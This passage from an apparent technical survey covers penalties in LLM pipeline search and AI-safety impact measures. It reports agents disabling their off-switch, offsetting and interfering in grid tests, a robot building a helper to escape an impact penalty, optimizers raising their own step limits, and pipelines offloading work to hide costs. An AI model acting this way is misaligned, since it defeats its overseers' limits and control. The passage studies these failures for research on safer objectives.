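On a graph of score against cost, configurations with the same penalised score lie on a straight line with slope λ, and the winner is the last point the line touches as it moves upwards. The line through A and D reaches a score of 0.864 at a cost of 4. B scores 0.86 and lies just below that line, so whatever the value of λ, A or D always has a higher penalised score than B. Points that can win in this way are called "supported". *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a study of software that helps people choose among trade-offs, notes that weighted sums generally find only supported points.

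The same theory applies in other fields. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which is about where to place material in a structure, gives two theorems. The first is that the winner of a weighted sum is always on the frontier if every weight is positive. The second is that every point on the frontier wins for some choice of weights if the attainable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A finite list of pipelines with a trade-off never meets that condition, though every point on its frontier may still win for some choice of weights. A textbook, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), warns that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions. If the frontier curves towards worse outcomes along its whole length, only its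 two end points can win.

In pipeline search, a small change in the penalty weight can therefore cause a large jump in the winning configuration's cost. After the repair, raising λ from 0.021 to 0.022 moves the winner's cost directly from 8 to 1.

No value of λ makes the weighted sum select B. This is correct if each unit of cost is worth a fixed amount of score to the user, because at any such rate A or D is a better choice. It is a mistake if λ stands in for a different kind of preference, such as a budget of 5 that the user cannot exceed, because B is the best configuration within that budget.

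### Judging by the worst shortfall

Another rule can reach every point on the frontier. It compares each configuration with an ideal point that combines the best score and the lowest cost found anywhere, here a score of 0.95 and a cost of 0. It then looks only at the larger of two weighted shortfalls:

T(c) = max{ 0.95 − M(c), w × P(c) }

Under the weighted Tchebycheff rule, the configuration with the lowest T wins. The weight w converts cost into score, as λ does in the weighted sum. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to tune pipelines for functionality and security together.

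| Configuration | Shortfall in score | Weighted cost at w = 0.02 | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| C before the repair | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| C after the repair | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| D | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Z | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

After the repair, B wins at w = 0.02 because neither of its shortfalls is large. The weighted sum with λ = 0.02 would choose D. Under the worst-shortfall rule, each of the five configurations wins for some range of w: D from zero up to about 0.011, then B up to 0.0375, A up to 0.55, C up to 1.7, and Z after that. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) shows more generally that, for problems in control theory, trying all the weights in this rule yields the whole frontier, including the parts that a weighted sum cannot reach.

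Before the repair, however, C wins at every w between about 0.009 and 1.7, and A never wins. C has a higher score and a lower cost than A, so any formula that prefers higher scores and lower costs will rank C above A. Only a better metric, or a measurement of something on which C does worse, can change that order.

Under the worst-shortfall rule, cost has no effect as long as the shortfall in score is larger. At w = 0.02, for example, a wasteful version of B with the same score and a cost of 4.5 would tie with B, so the rule needs a tie-breaker to select B.

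The ideal point can also depend on an exploit. The best score of 0.95 belongs to D. If engineers found D's exploit and deleted D after repairing the metric for C, the best score would be B's 0.86. The score shortfall would then be 0.06 for A and 0 for B. With w still at 0.02, T would be 0.06 for A and 0.08 for B, so A would win instead of B. D's exploit therefore affects the choice between A and B even though D itself loses. A fixed reference, such as a perfect score of 1, prevents this. A weighted sum also avoids the problem, because the order of two configurations depends only on their own scores and costs.

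### Caps and quality floors

A cap of 2 rules out B and D. Under that cap, C wins with 0.88 before the repair, and A wins with 0.80 after it. Caps can also select configurations that a weighted sum misses. For example, a cap of 5 selects B after the repair.

Under a penalty, an exploit can still win if its score rises enough. At λ = 0.025, A beats D after the repair by 0.775 to 0.75, but if the optimizer improved D's exploit until it scored a perfect 1.00, D would win with 0.80. A cap of 2 excludes D whatever it scores. However, the cap also excludes good configurations that exceed it, and it doesn't reward savings below the limit. Under the cap, a configuration that scored 0.801 at a cost of 2 would beat A, although it costs twice as much and scores only 0.001 higher.

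*SCOPE* sets a minimum on quality rather than a maximum on cost. The minimum is 99% of the quality of a reference pipeline that uses GPT-5.2, the most expensive of 23 candidate models, in every module. The search tests candidates one query at a time and keeps a confidence range for the cost and quality of each. It drops candidates that look too poor or too expensive, and accepts a new best only when, based on its confidence range, its quality is above the minimum with high probability.

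On queries that the search had not used, the chosen pipelines cost 2% to 5% as much as the reference and scored higher on all three tasks:

| Task | Quality of the reference | Quality of the choice | Cost relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries from questions | 0.34 | 0.41 | 3% |
| Converting data between formats | 0.37 | 0.39 | 5% |
| Filling gaps in tables | 0.74 | 0.88 | 2% |

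On these test queries, the pipeline with the most expensive model in every module was far from the frontier, so there was no trade-off between cost and quality, and any positive weight on cost would have ranked the cheaper pipelines higher. But the search still has to look for them. LLMSelector, a competing method that maximises quality and ignores cost, matched the reference in both cost and quality on two of the three tasks.

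A competing method called cEI also looks for the cheapest configuration above the floor, but its guarantee assumes noise-free measurements. On new queries, its choices cost 10 to 14 times as much as *SCOPE*'s. On the data-conversion task, cEI's choice met the floor during the search but scored 0.34 on new queries, below the reference's 0.37. The choices of two other methods fell to 0.24 and 0.20. *SCOPE* attributes cEI's failure to choosing configurations right at the threshold, which can pass with a little luck. *SCOPE*'s confidence test tends to leave a margin. Likewise, a configuration that barely stays below a cost cap on the test tasks may well exceed it in use.

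A floor gives no credit for quality above it, so it cannot express a preference for a more accurate but more expensive pipeline. On the data-conversion task, random search happened to find a pipeline that scored 0.51 on the new queries at $0.50 per thousand, while the one *SCOPE* chose scored 0.39 at $0.22. By the exchange-rate rule, anyone who values a percentage point of accuracy at more than about 2.3 cents per thousand queries would prefer the pipeline from random search.

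Limits can also improve what a search finds, though the evidence for this comes from the design of neural networks, not pipelines. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) built AgentNAS, in which a language model designs a network and an ordinary search algorithm refines it. On three tasks, they repeated the search with a limit on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They stated the limit in the language model's instructions and rejected any candidate that exceeded it before training.

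| Task | Error without the ceiling | Error with the ceiling | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (sorting photographs into 100 classes) | 15.50% | 18.10% | 26.0 → 4.1 |
| Satellite (classifying satellite time series) | 10.85% | 9.35% | 54.7 → 3.3 |
| Cosmic (finding cosmic-ray marks in telescope images) | 0.051 | 0.014 | 11.2 → 0.29 |

A ceiling only removes options, so it could never improve the result of an exhaustive search with exact scores. The gains on two tasks therefore suggest that the search without a ceiling had missed good small networks. Jeong and colleagues observe that, under the ceiling, the designs relied less on size and more on processing suited to the task, such as taking the logarithm of the telescope data. They ran each of these searches only once. When they repeated the search without a ceiling ten times on six other tasks, the standard deviation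 of the error was about 3 to 4 points on three of them. The Satellite gain of 1.5 points could be chance, but the drop of more than two-thirds on Cosmic is harder to attribute to chance.

The Cosmic result also shows that limiting one resource doesn't necessarily reduce another. The ceiling restricted only the number of parameters. The network with the ceiling has nearly forty times fewer parameters, but it needs 10.2 billion operations instead of 8.4 billion.

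### Turning a cap into a weight

Caps and penalties are closely related in mathematics. To find the configuration with the highest M(c) whose cost P(c) is at most B, one can write

L(c, λ) = M(c) − λ[P(c) − B]

The number λ is then a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λB is the same for every configuration, so the configuration that maximises L also maximises the familiar M − λP. What remains is to find a λ whose winner respects the cap. A simple procedure raises λ when the current winner is over budget and lowers it when there is money left:

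λ ← max(0, λ + η[P(c) − B])

where η is a small step size.

Ceyhan points out that numerical weights are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the scales and units of the objectives. With a multiplier, the designer instead sets a budget in dollars or tokens, and the procedure finds the weight.

The multiplier λ also sets how much an extra unit of a limited resource must add to the objective to be worth using. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) divides a fixed amount of compute among many questions. Once λ is known, the method treats each question separately, choosing the amount of compute that maximizes expected accuracy minus λ times the compute used. At λ = 0, using compute carries no penalty, and every question gets the maximum. *ZEBRA* (2026) divides one budget among the phases of a multi-agent pipeline. Each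 phase that receives some money, but less than its upper limit, gets money until one more unit would add exactly λ to the objective. Total spending never rises as λ rises, so the method can find the right λ by bisection.

*CLAUSE* (2025), a method for answering questions from a graph of linked facts, sets separate caps on edges explored, latency and tokens, and gives each cap its own multiplier. Under certain smoothness conditions, each multiplier at the optimum equals the accuracy gained by loosening its cap by one unit, which economists call the shadow price. A multiplier near zero means the cap hardly restricts anything.

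The smoothness conditions fail when the choice is among a short list of finished configurations. In the repaired example, suppose the cap is 2, the step size is 0.001 and the starting weight is 0.021. D wins the first round at 6 over budget, so λ rises to 0.027. A wins the next six rounds at 1 under budget, so λ falls step by step back to 0.021. D then wins again, and the cycle repeats without settling. The average cost over each seven-round cycle is exactly 2, but one round in seven uses D, the costly exploit, at four times the cap.

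The cycle corresponds to a mixed policy that sends one task in seven to D and the rest to A. Its average cost is 2 and its average measured score is 0.821, which is better than A's 0.80. Methods that choose a pipeline for each query can use such mixtures, and the caps in *CLAUSE* apply to averages. A search that must deliver a single configuration can't use them. Any fixed weight between 0.0214 and 0.70 gives such a search the same result as a cap of 2, but no weight gives the same result as a cap of 5, because that cap selects B and no weight does.

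*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses multipliers to control how often an agent overspends. Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises when more than an allowed share of runs go over budget and falls when fewer do. If a multiplier settles at a positive value without being capped by an upper limit, exactly the allowed share of runs go over budget.

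Keeping to a limit on average or in most runs is often good enough for money, but usually not for permissions. A pipeline that uses administrator rights on only one task in seven still has those rights, and its low average use doesn't limit the damage if that task goes wrong.

### Enforcing a cap at run time

Even a strict cap in the search applies only to costs measured on test tasks. A pipeline may stay within the cap on every test task and then, in use, hit an error that makes it repeat the same call for hours.

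In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public records of 21 agent-software projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another $235 in four days. No one prevented any of the 63 overruns before a user had paid for it. The full catalogue has 110 entries because it also includes missing features and requests for spending controls. The most common pattern is the retry loop, with 27 entries, although two raters agreed only moderately on how to sort entries into patterns. Khan chose projects partly because their records mentioned budget problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects but not how common they are.

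Many of the limits that engineers rely on do not cap spending. Khan ran the same retry loop under five common mechanisms with a fixed budget, and all five exceeded it in 30 runs out of 30. Three limit the number of steps or turns, which is a poor guide to cost when calls differ in length. In a similar test on one provider's model, spending under such a limit reached almost 14 times the budget. The other two track spending but check it after each call, so they let one call exceed the budget before they refuse the next. Khan's mechanism reserves a high estimate of the cost before each call and refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. It stayed within budget in all 30 runs.

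Pipelines with several agents can also exceed a shared budget when one agent checks it before the others have recorded their use. In another test, three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call used 23. In all 30 runs, all three agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded its use, so together they used 69. When the program let only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve its share, the overrun never happened. The model ran with almost no randomness, so the 30 repeats confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice. A correctly written counter in ordinary Python prevented the overrun as well as Khan's specialised code did. With the specialised code, however, a programmer cannot forget the safeguard, because the faulty version will not compile.

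Reserving money in advance makes a cap stricter than its stated limit when the reservation exceeds the actual cost. The program reserved 31 units for each call, so only one agent could run under the cap of 60, although two calls would have cost 46. By default, Khan's mechanism reserves four to six times the actual cost. With reasoning models, the reservation can instead be too small, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit on output length does not cover.

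A search should test its candidates under the same enforced cap that will apply in use. Otherwise a configuration can win because of long runs that the cap will later cut short. The optimizer also has to be unable to change the code that enforces the cap, because a search that can edit its own limit can raise it. In experiments by Ursekar and colleagues, the step limit was among the settings that optimizers changed.

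## What did research on impact measures find?

None of the pipeline objectives described so far penalises side effects. Researchers working on impact measures started from side effects and rarely considered running costs. Their work mostly concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts step by step in an environment and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. A designer can easily reward such an agent for carrying a box across a room, but can't list every object it should leave alone on the way. An impact measure replaces the list with one general penalty for changing things.

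*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave a reason to expect that one penalty could serve many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture. The paper also suggested penalising influence, so that an agent avoids positions where it could easily cause side effects. A penalty on a pipeline's permissions has much the same purpose.

### One formula, three choices

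Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the proposals into one form:

R(s) = R₀(s) − λ d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, R₀ is the reward that the designer specified for the task, b is the baseline state used for comparison, and d measures how far s is from b. This objective has the same form as the penalised objective for pipelines, including the weight λ, but it penalises a distance between two states of the world instead of a count of tokens or tools.

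### Low impact, reachability and attainable utility

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were thinking of very powerful systems with harmless-sounding goals. Shutting down the whole internet, for example, would be one way to keep spam out of an account. They proposed the objective

U = u − λI

where u measures success at the task and I is the impact. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. One of the measures they offer describes the world by billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares probabilities:

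I = max over v of |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

Here v is one possible set of values for all those quantities, and the AI estimates how likely v is when the AI is on and when it is off. Taking over the world would disturb many of the quantities, while the effect of filtering a few more messages would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted u to have an upper limit, so that no success at the task could offset a very large impact.

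Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a measure that a program can compute exactly in a small world. It penalises the agent for losing access to possible states. In a world without chance events, let reach(x, y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route from state x to state y and γ is 1 or slightly less. If no route exists, reach(x, y) is 0. With n possible states, the relative reachability penalty is

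d(s, b) = (1/n) Σ max[reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0]

where the sum runs over every state y.

An invented world containing only two vases has four states, all reachable while both vases are intact. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes two of the states unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. Krakovna and colleagues tested this weakness with a box that blocks the way to a goal. Agents with the older measure took the shortest path and pushed the box permanently into a corner, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer path that left the box movable.

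The third proposal, attainable utility preservation, measures what the agent is able to achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task, and penalised changes in its ability to pursue them:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 after doing nothing. If an action breaks a tool and lowers one value to 5, the fraction is 5/20 = 0.25. It is the same if an action obtains a master key and raises one value to 15. Relative reachability counts only losses, so the key would add nothing to its penalty.

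Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses because of cases like shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides in the factory keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. That is a gain relative to the baseline, so a measure of losses alone would not penalise it. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that Turner and colleagues' measure also discourages an agent from amassing power or improving itself. Of the three proposals, this one is therefore the most directly relevant to pipelines that gather resources.

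The auxiliary goals can be random because the abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase or decrease together. Broken factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers intended but failed to specify. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

### The sushi belt and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

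- the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began
- inaction, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted
- stepwise inaction, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action

Their sushi test takes place on a small grid with a conveyor belt. The belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish.

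If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the agent is penalised once the person eats it, because no state with uneaten sushi can then be reached. The agent can avoid the penalty by stepping onto the dish's square on its way, which knocks the sushi off the belt and leaves the person hungry. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interference, agents with this baseline scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing, so the meal does not count as a change.

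In the vase test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent receives 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline compares the agent's world with one where it never acted. The agent takes the vase off and collects the points, while in the baseline world the vase reaches the end and breaks. The agent then receives a penalty at every further step because its vase is intact. So it puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, and the penalties stop because the two worlds match again.

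This is called offsetting. Agents with relative reachability and γ = 0.99 learned to offset and scored 0, against 0.98 for an agent without a penalty. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive because, once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone. Relative reachability with γ = 1 also passed, even with the inaction baseline, because an agent with an intact vase can still break it later, so it has lost no options.

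Turner and colleagues varied the design choices one at a time in five similar grids. Depending on the grid, an agent passed if it kept a crate out of a corner, avoided bumping into a person, left its own off-switch working, did not put a rescued vase back, or let a pallet continue toward a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
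| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same with the starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| The same with the inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The starting-state baseline led the agent to interfere with the pallet, and the inaction baseline led to offsetting. Counting only losses left the agent free to disable its off-switch. A simpler version of the full method also failed the off-switch test, because it compared only the immediate effects of an action and the shutdown came later. The successful version simulated several steps ahead.

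The stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to offset its effects, even when offsetting is desirable. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, but keep changes that are the purpose of the task, such as saving a vase it was asked to rescue. None of the baselines they reviewed makes this distinction.

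One proposed remedy is to allow offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, since its rewards continue after the task is done. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion.

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless, but an agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the comparison world spills the coffee too.

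*All’s Well That Ends Well* spreads the penalty over time in another way, with what it calls distance-impact penalties. If dₜ is the distance from the baseline at step t, the penalty for that step is γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ. Over a run of T steps, with step t discounted by γᵗ, the penalties add up to

Σ γᵗ(γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ) = γᵀd_T − d₀

because all the distances in between cancel. If the agent starts at the baseline, d₀ is zero and the total depends only on the final distance. An agent that opens a door and later closes it therefore ends with no penalty for the door. But if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, putting the rescued vase back still reduces the total. The method encourages good offsetting and bad offsetting alike.

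### A larger test in the Game of Life

Turner and colleagues' grids each had at most a few dozen states and one possible side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to randomly generated worlds with billions of states, using a test suite that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offers as a benchmark for research on side effects. The worlds follow Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread.

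The agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. In three tasks it earns reward for gray cells in marked areas, and in a fourth for removing red cells. Green cells don't affect the reward and stand for everything the agent should leave alone. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by the distance between the pattern of green cells at the end of a run and the pattern that would have formed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

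The agent received no information about which cells mattered. In the standard schedule, it moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, another network learned to estimate how well the agent could pursue this goal from any position. The agent then trained on its actual task for 3.9 million steps with the attainable utility penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. For each task, the researchers generally used four sets of eight worlds and trained five agents on each set. The table compares these agents with others that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

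| Task | Side effects relative to no penalty | Reward relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | higher |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The attainable utility penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks and lowered the reward on only one. Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. Agents trained with it caused fewer side effects than those trained with attainable utility on two of the tasks, but they always earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing, they usually earned none. The starting-state baseline is again the problem, since the agent doesn't cause most of the changes in such a world.

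The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings kept 98% of the reward but produced just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, instead of 28%. The results varied with the worlds the generator produced. The main comparison also tested agents in the worlds they had trained in. But in further runs where every episode used a new world, even the worst penalised setting produced fewer side effects than no penalty.

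Earlier work had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of perfect behaviour but not necessarily of learned behaviour. They suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn, much as the parameter ceiling may have helped AgentNAS.

Some results remain unexplained. Agents with more than two auxiliary goals did poorly, even though extra goals had reduced side effects in the small grids.

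### Which changes should count?

Every action physically changes the world, if only by moving air molecules, so someone has to decide which changes an impact measure should count. Critics argue that this decision brings human values back into a method meant to avoid specifying them. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would count as a much smaller impact than shifting those orbits.

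Lindner and colleagues give a more practical example. A controller runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It can choose between a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste and one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste, such as oxygen. The penalty is smaller for the toxic reaction, so the controller prefers it. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, does not help, because the controller shuts the plant down if the weight is high and still prefers the toxic reaction if it is lower.

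In a 2019 forum thread, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one participant argued that a workable measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes, and that anyone who had such a description could teach an AI human values directly without the measure. Krakovna partly agreed in the same thread, and expected random auxiliary goals in the real world to depend mostly on the positions of air molecules. But Krakovna thought a measure could depend on human values as long as it was easier to design than a full account of them. Naiff and Goel give some reasons why it might be easier. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change. And if a measure overstates the impact of an action, the agent becomes somewhat less useful but does no extra harm.

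The Game of Life results only weakly support this reply. Green patterns are conspicuous in the agent's observations, so almost any goal based on those observations will be sensitive to them. A camera in a real room, by contrast, would pick up many changes that nobody cares about.

A penalty on all change also discourages good changes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty would discourage the controller in the chemical plant from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do it. Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect which changes they value, but then they again have to specify values. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's intended output, such as a message to its operators, and penalising every other effect. The message could then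 do a lot of good, but it could also be dangerous, because the penalty no longer covers it.

### Between idle and dangerous

A large enough penalty weight λ stops the agent from doing its task. In Turner and colleagues' small grids, the threshold follows from the formula. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue the auxiliary goals and each Qᵢ(s, a) falls to zero. The fraction then becomes 1 and the reward for success is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. In the Game of Life, agents became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

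Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it is safe to start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the AI does something useful. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then behave dangerously after the next one. For some tasks, there may be no weight at which the AI is both safe and useful. Naiff and Goel add that the people lowering the weight may not notice when they have gone too far, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they cannot.

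The experiments found usable weights but cannot settle this dispute, because no agent in a small grid can do anything catastrophic. Rohin Shah, quoted by a participant in the forum thread, expected it to be hard to design a measure that does not depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and still leaves the AI useful.

Unpredictable environments make the problem worse. If walking around changes next month's weather, a detailed measure penalises every action heavily, and the agent stays idle unless the penalty's weight is very low. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that random disturbances average out. Another option is to count only effects the agent can predict, but Krakovna warned in the thread that this could encourage an agent to cause unpredictable effects on purpose.

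*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the weight λ while the system is running, so the designer does not have to guess a fixed value. It uses a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Like other limits that hold only on average, this one offers little protection against a single irreversible failure.

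### Helpers that escape the count

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong shows that an agent can exploit this by building a helper. He imagines a robot that assembles a second robot from nearby parts and programs it to leave the first robot's ability to pursue the auxiliary goal unchanged as long as the first robot is pursuing that goal, and otherwise to do anything it likes.

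The penalty depends on how well the first robot could pursue the auxiliary goal if it tried. The helper would not interfere with that attempt, so building it leaves the first robot's ability unchanged and brings no penalty. Once the helper is running, the first robot does nothing for the rest of the episode, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes. Meanwhile, the helper pursues the task without restriction.

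The inaction baseline is harder to evade with a helper. A penalty on lost abilities still works, because a robot that gives its legs to an independent helper has lost abilities. A penalty on gained abilities is weaker, because it no longer keeps the robot and helper from acquiring the power to do something, but it still applies if they use that power to change what the penalty measures. The evasion also works only if the robot gives up control of the helper, since a helper that obeys the robot adds to the robot's abilities and so to the penalty.

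Naiff and Goel note that an agent's helper could be a person it persuades to do the work, rather than a robot. They also note that a measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, which uses billions of quantities, does not depend on who caused a change. But even that measure can miss the combined impact of many AIs, which may be large even if each AI's impact is low.

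### Comparison with pipeline penalties

The penalties in pipeline search leave out most of this machinery.

| Penalty | Baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or tool calls | none (the count starts at zero) | resources used |
| Types of tool in SHIFT | the tools that the benchmark requires | tools available |
| Relative reachability | usually one form of inaction | states the agent can no longer reach |
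| Attainable utility | doing nothing at this step | change in the ability to pursue other goals |

A token or tool-call penalty has a weight but no baseline and no measure of what changed in the world. It cannot cause the interference or offsetting seen in the sushi and vase tests, because extra actions only add to the count. But because it doesn't measure what changed, it is a poor guide to harm. One call that deletes a customer database is penalized less than a thousand calls that only read it. The penalty also discourages useful offsetting, since a pipeline that deletes its temporary files and gives back access it no longer needs uses more calls than one that does neither.

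Permission penalties are closer to attainable utility, because both depend on what a system could do, not only on what it does. But SHIFT's flat penalty treats all types of tool alike, much as the chemical plant's penalty treats a kilogram of oxygen like a kilogram of poison. Attainable utility would distinguish a harmless tool from a powerful one, but it requires estimates of how well the agent could pursue other goals. In the Game of Life, learning these estimates for one goal took a million steps. A search that compares a few hundred finished configurations doesn't provide comparable data for learning them.

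The lessons about the weight apply well to pipeline tuning. Among the previous section's invented configurations, an idle one also won at a high λ, and there were the same sudden jumps. Pipeline engineers can deal with these problems more easily, however. Once the candidates have run, engineers can use the recorded scores and costs to rank them again under any weight, and can inspect each winner before anyone uses it. An agent that learns from a penalised reward has to train again for each new weight.

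The helper problem also applies here, though only by analogy. If a penalty counts only the tokens used by a pipeline's own models, a configuration can lower it by passing work to an outside service that runs its own model, or by scheduling a job to run after the measurement ends. Armstrong's robot has to plan its way around the penalty, but a pipeline search can do so without planning, because the optimizer keeps any configuration that scores well and has a low penalty, whatever made the penalty low. Token counts and permissions therefore have to cover everything that a pipeline starts or calls.

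The findings about baselines matter when a designer adds a penalty for side effects. Engineers can often reset a test environment and run it again without the pipeline, which gives them the inaction baseline directly. The starting state works just as well if nothing else changes in that environment. But if other people are editing the workspace, a penalty on every difference from the starting state would favour a configuration that reverts their edits, just as such a penalty led the agent to take away the sushi.

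The designer must also decide when to measure impact. Comparing only the final state, as distance-impact penalties in effect do, gives a pipeline credit for undoing its side effects, but it misses temporary harm, such as making a private file public for an hour.

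## Do token and tool-call penalties remove waste or needed work?

A penalty on tokens or tool calls applies to wasted and useful steps alike. A second web search adds the same amount to the penalty whether the agent is repeating itself or checking a doubtful answer. Most controlled evidence on what these penalties remove comes from training model weights, where researchers compare runs that differ only in the reward. Only a few papers on pipeline methods, such as those on MaAS and ASPO, vary the penalty alone.

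### What carries over from training

Nearly all the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model answers each question several times, and training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The mean and standard deviation cover the group of attempts at the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a tiny penalty. Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct and each tool call lowers the reward by λ. Three attempts use one call and the fourth uses three. Because λ cancels out, the first three always get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Without a penalty, a single wrong answer among three correct ones also gets −1.73. Training therefore discourages two extra calls on an easy question as strongly as it would discourage a mistake.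 *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) calls this problem sign reversal, because a correct answer ends up with a negative advantage.

A search that ranks finished configurations doesn't rescale their scores in this way. At λ = 0.001 per call, two extra calls lower a configuration's score by 0.002, which has little effect beyond breaking ties.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) observes that a temporary decline in tool calls can become permanent during training, because a model that stops calling tools produces fewer attempts with tools for later rounds to learn from. A pipeline search with an archive, by contrast, keeps its tool-using candidates.

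For both reasons, training experiments probably exaggerate how abruptly a penalty acts. They are better evidence of which behaviour a formula favours. They also show how much tool use a model can drop before accuracy falls, but a model in training can learn to do without a tool, whereas a pipeline built around a frozen model has less room to adapt.

### Coverage, economy or both

The clearest comparison of rewards comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*. They trained models on jobs made of several sub-tasks, most of which required a tool. If a job has n sub-tasks and the model solves s of them with c tool calls, then

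recall r = s / n

precision p = s / c

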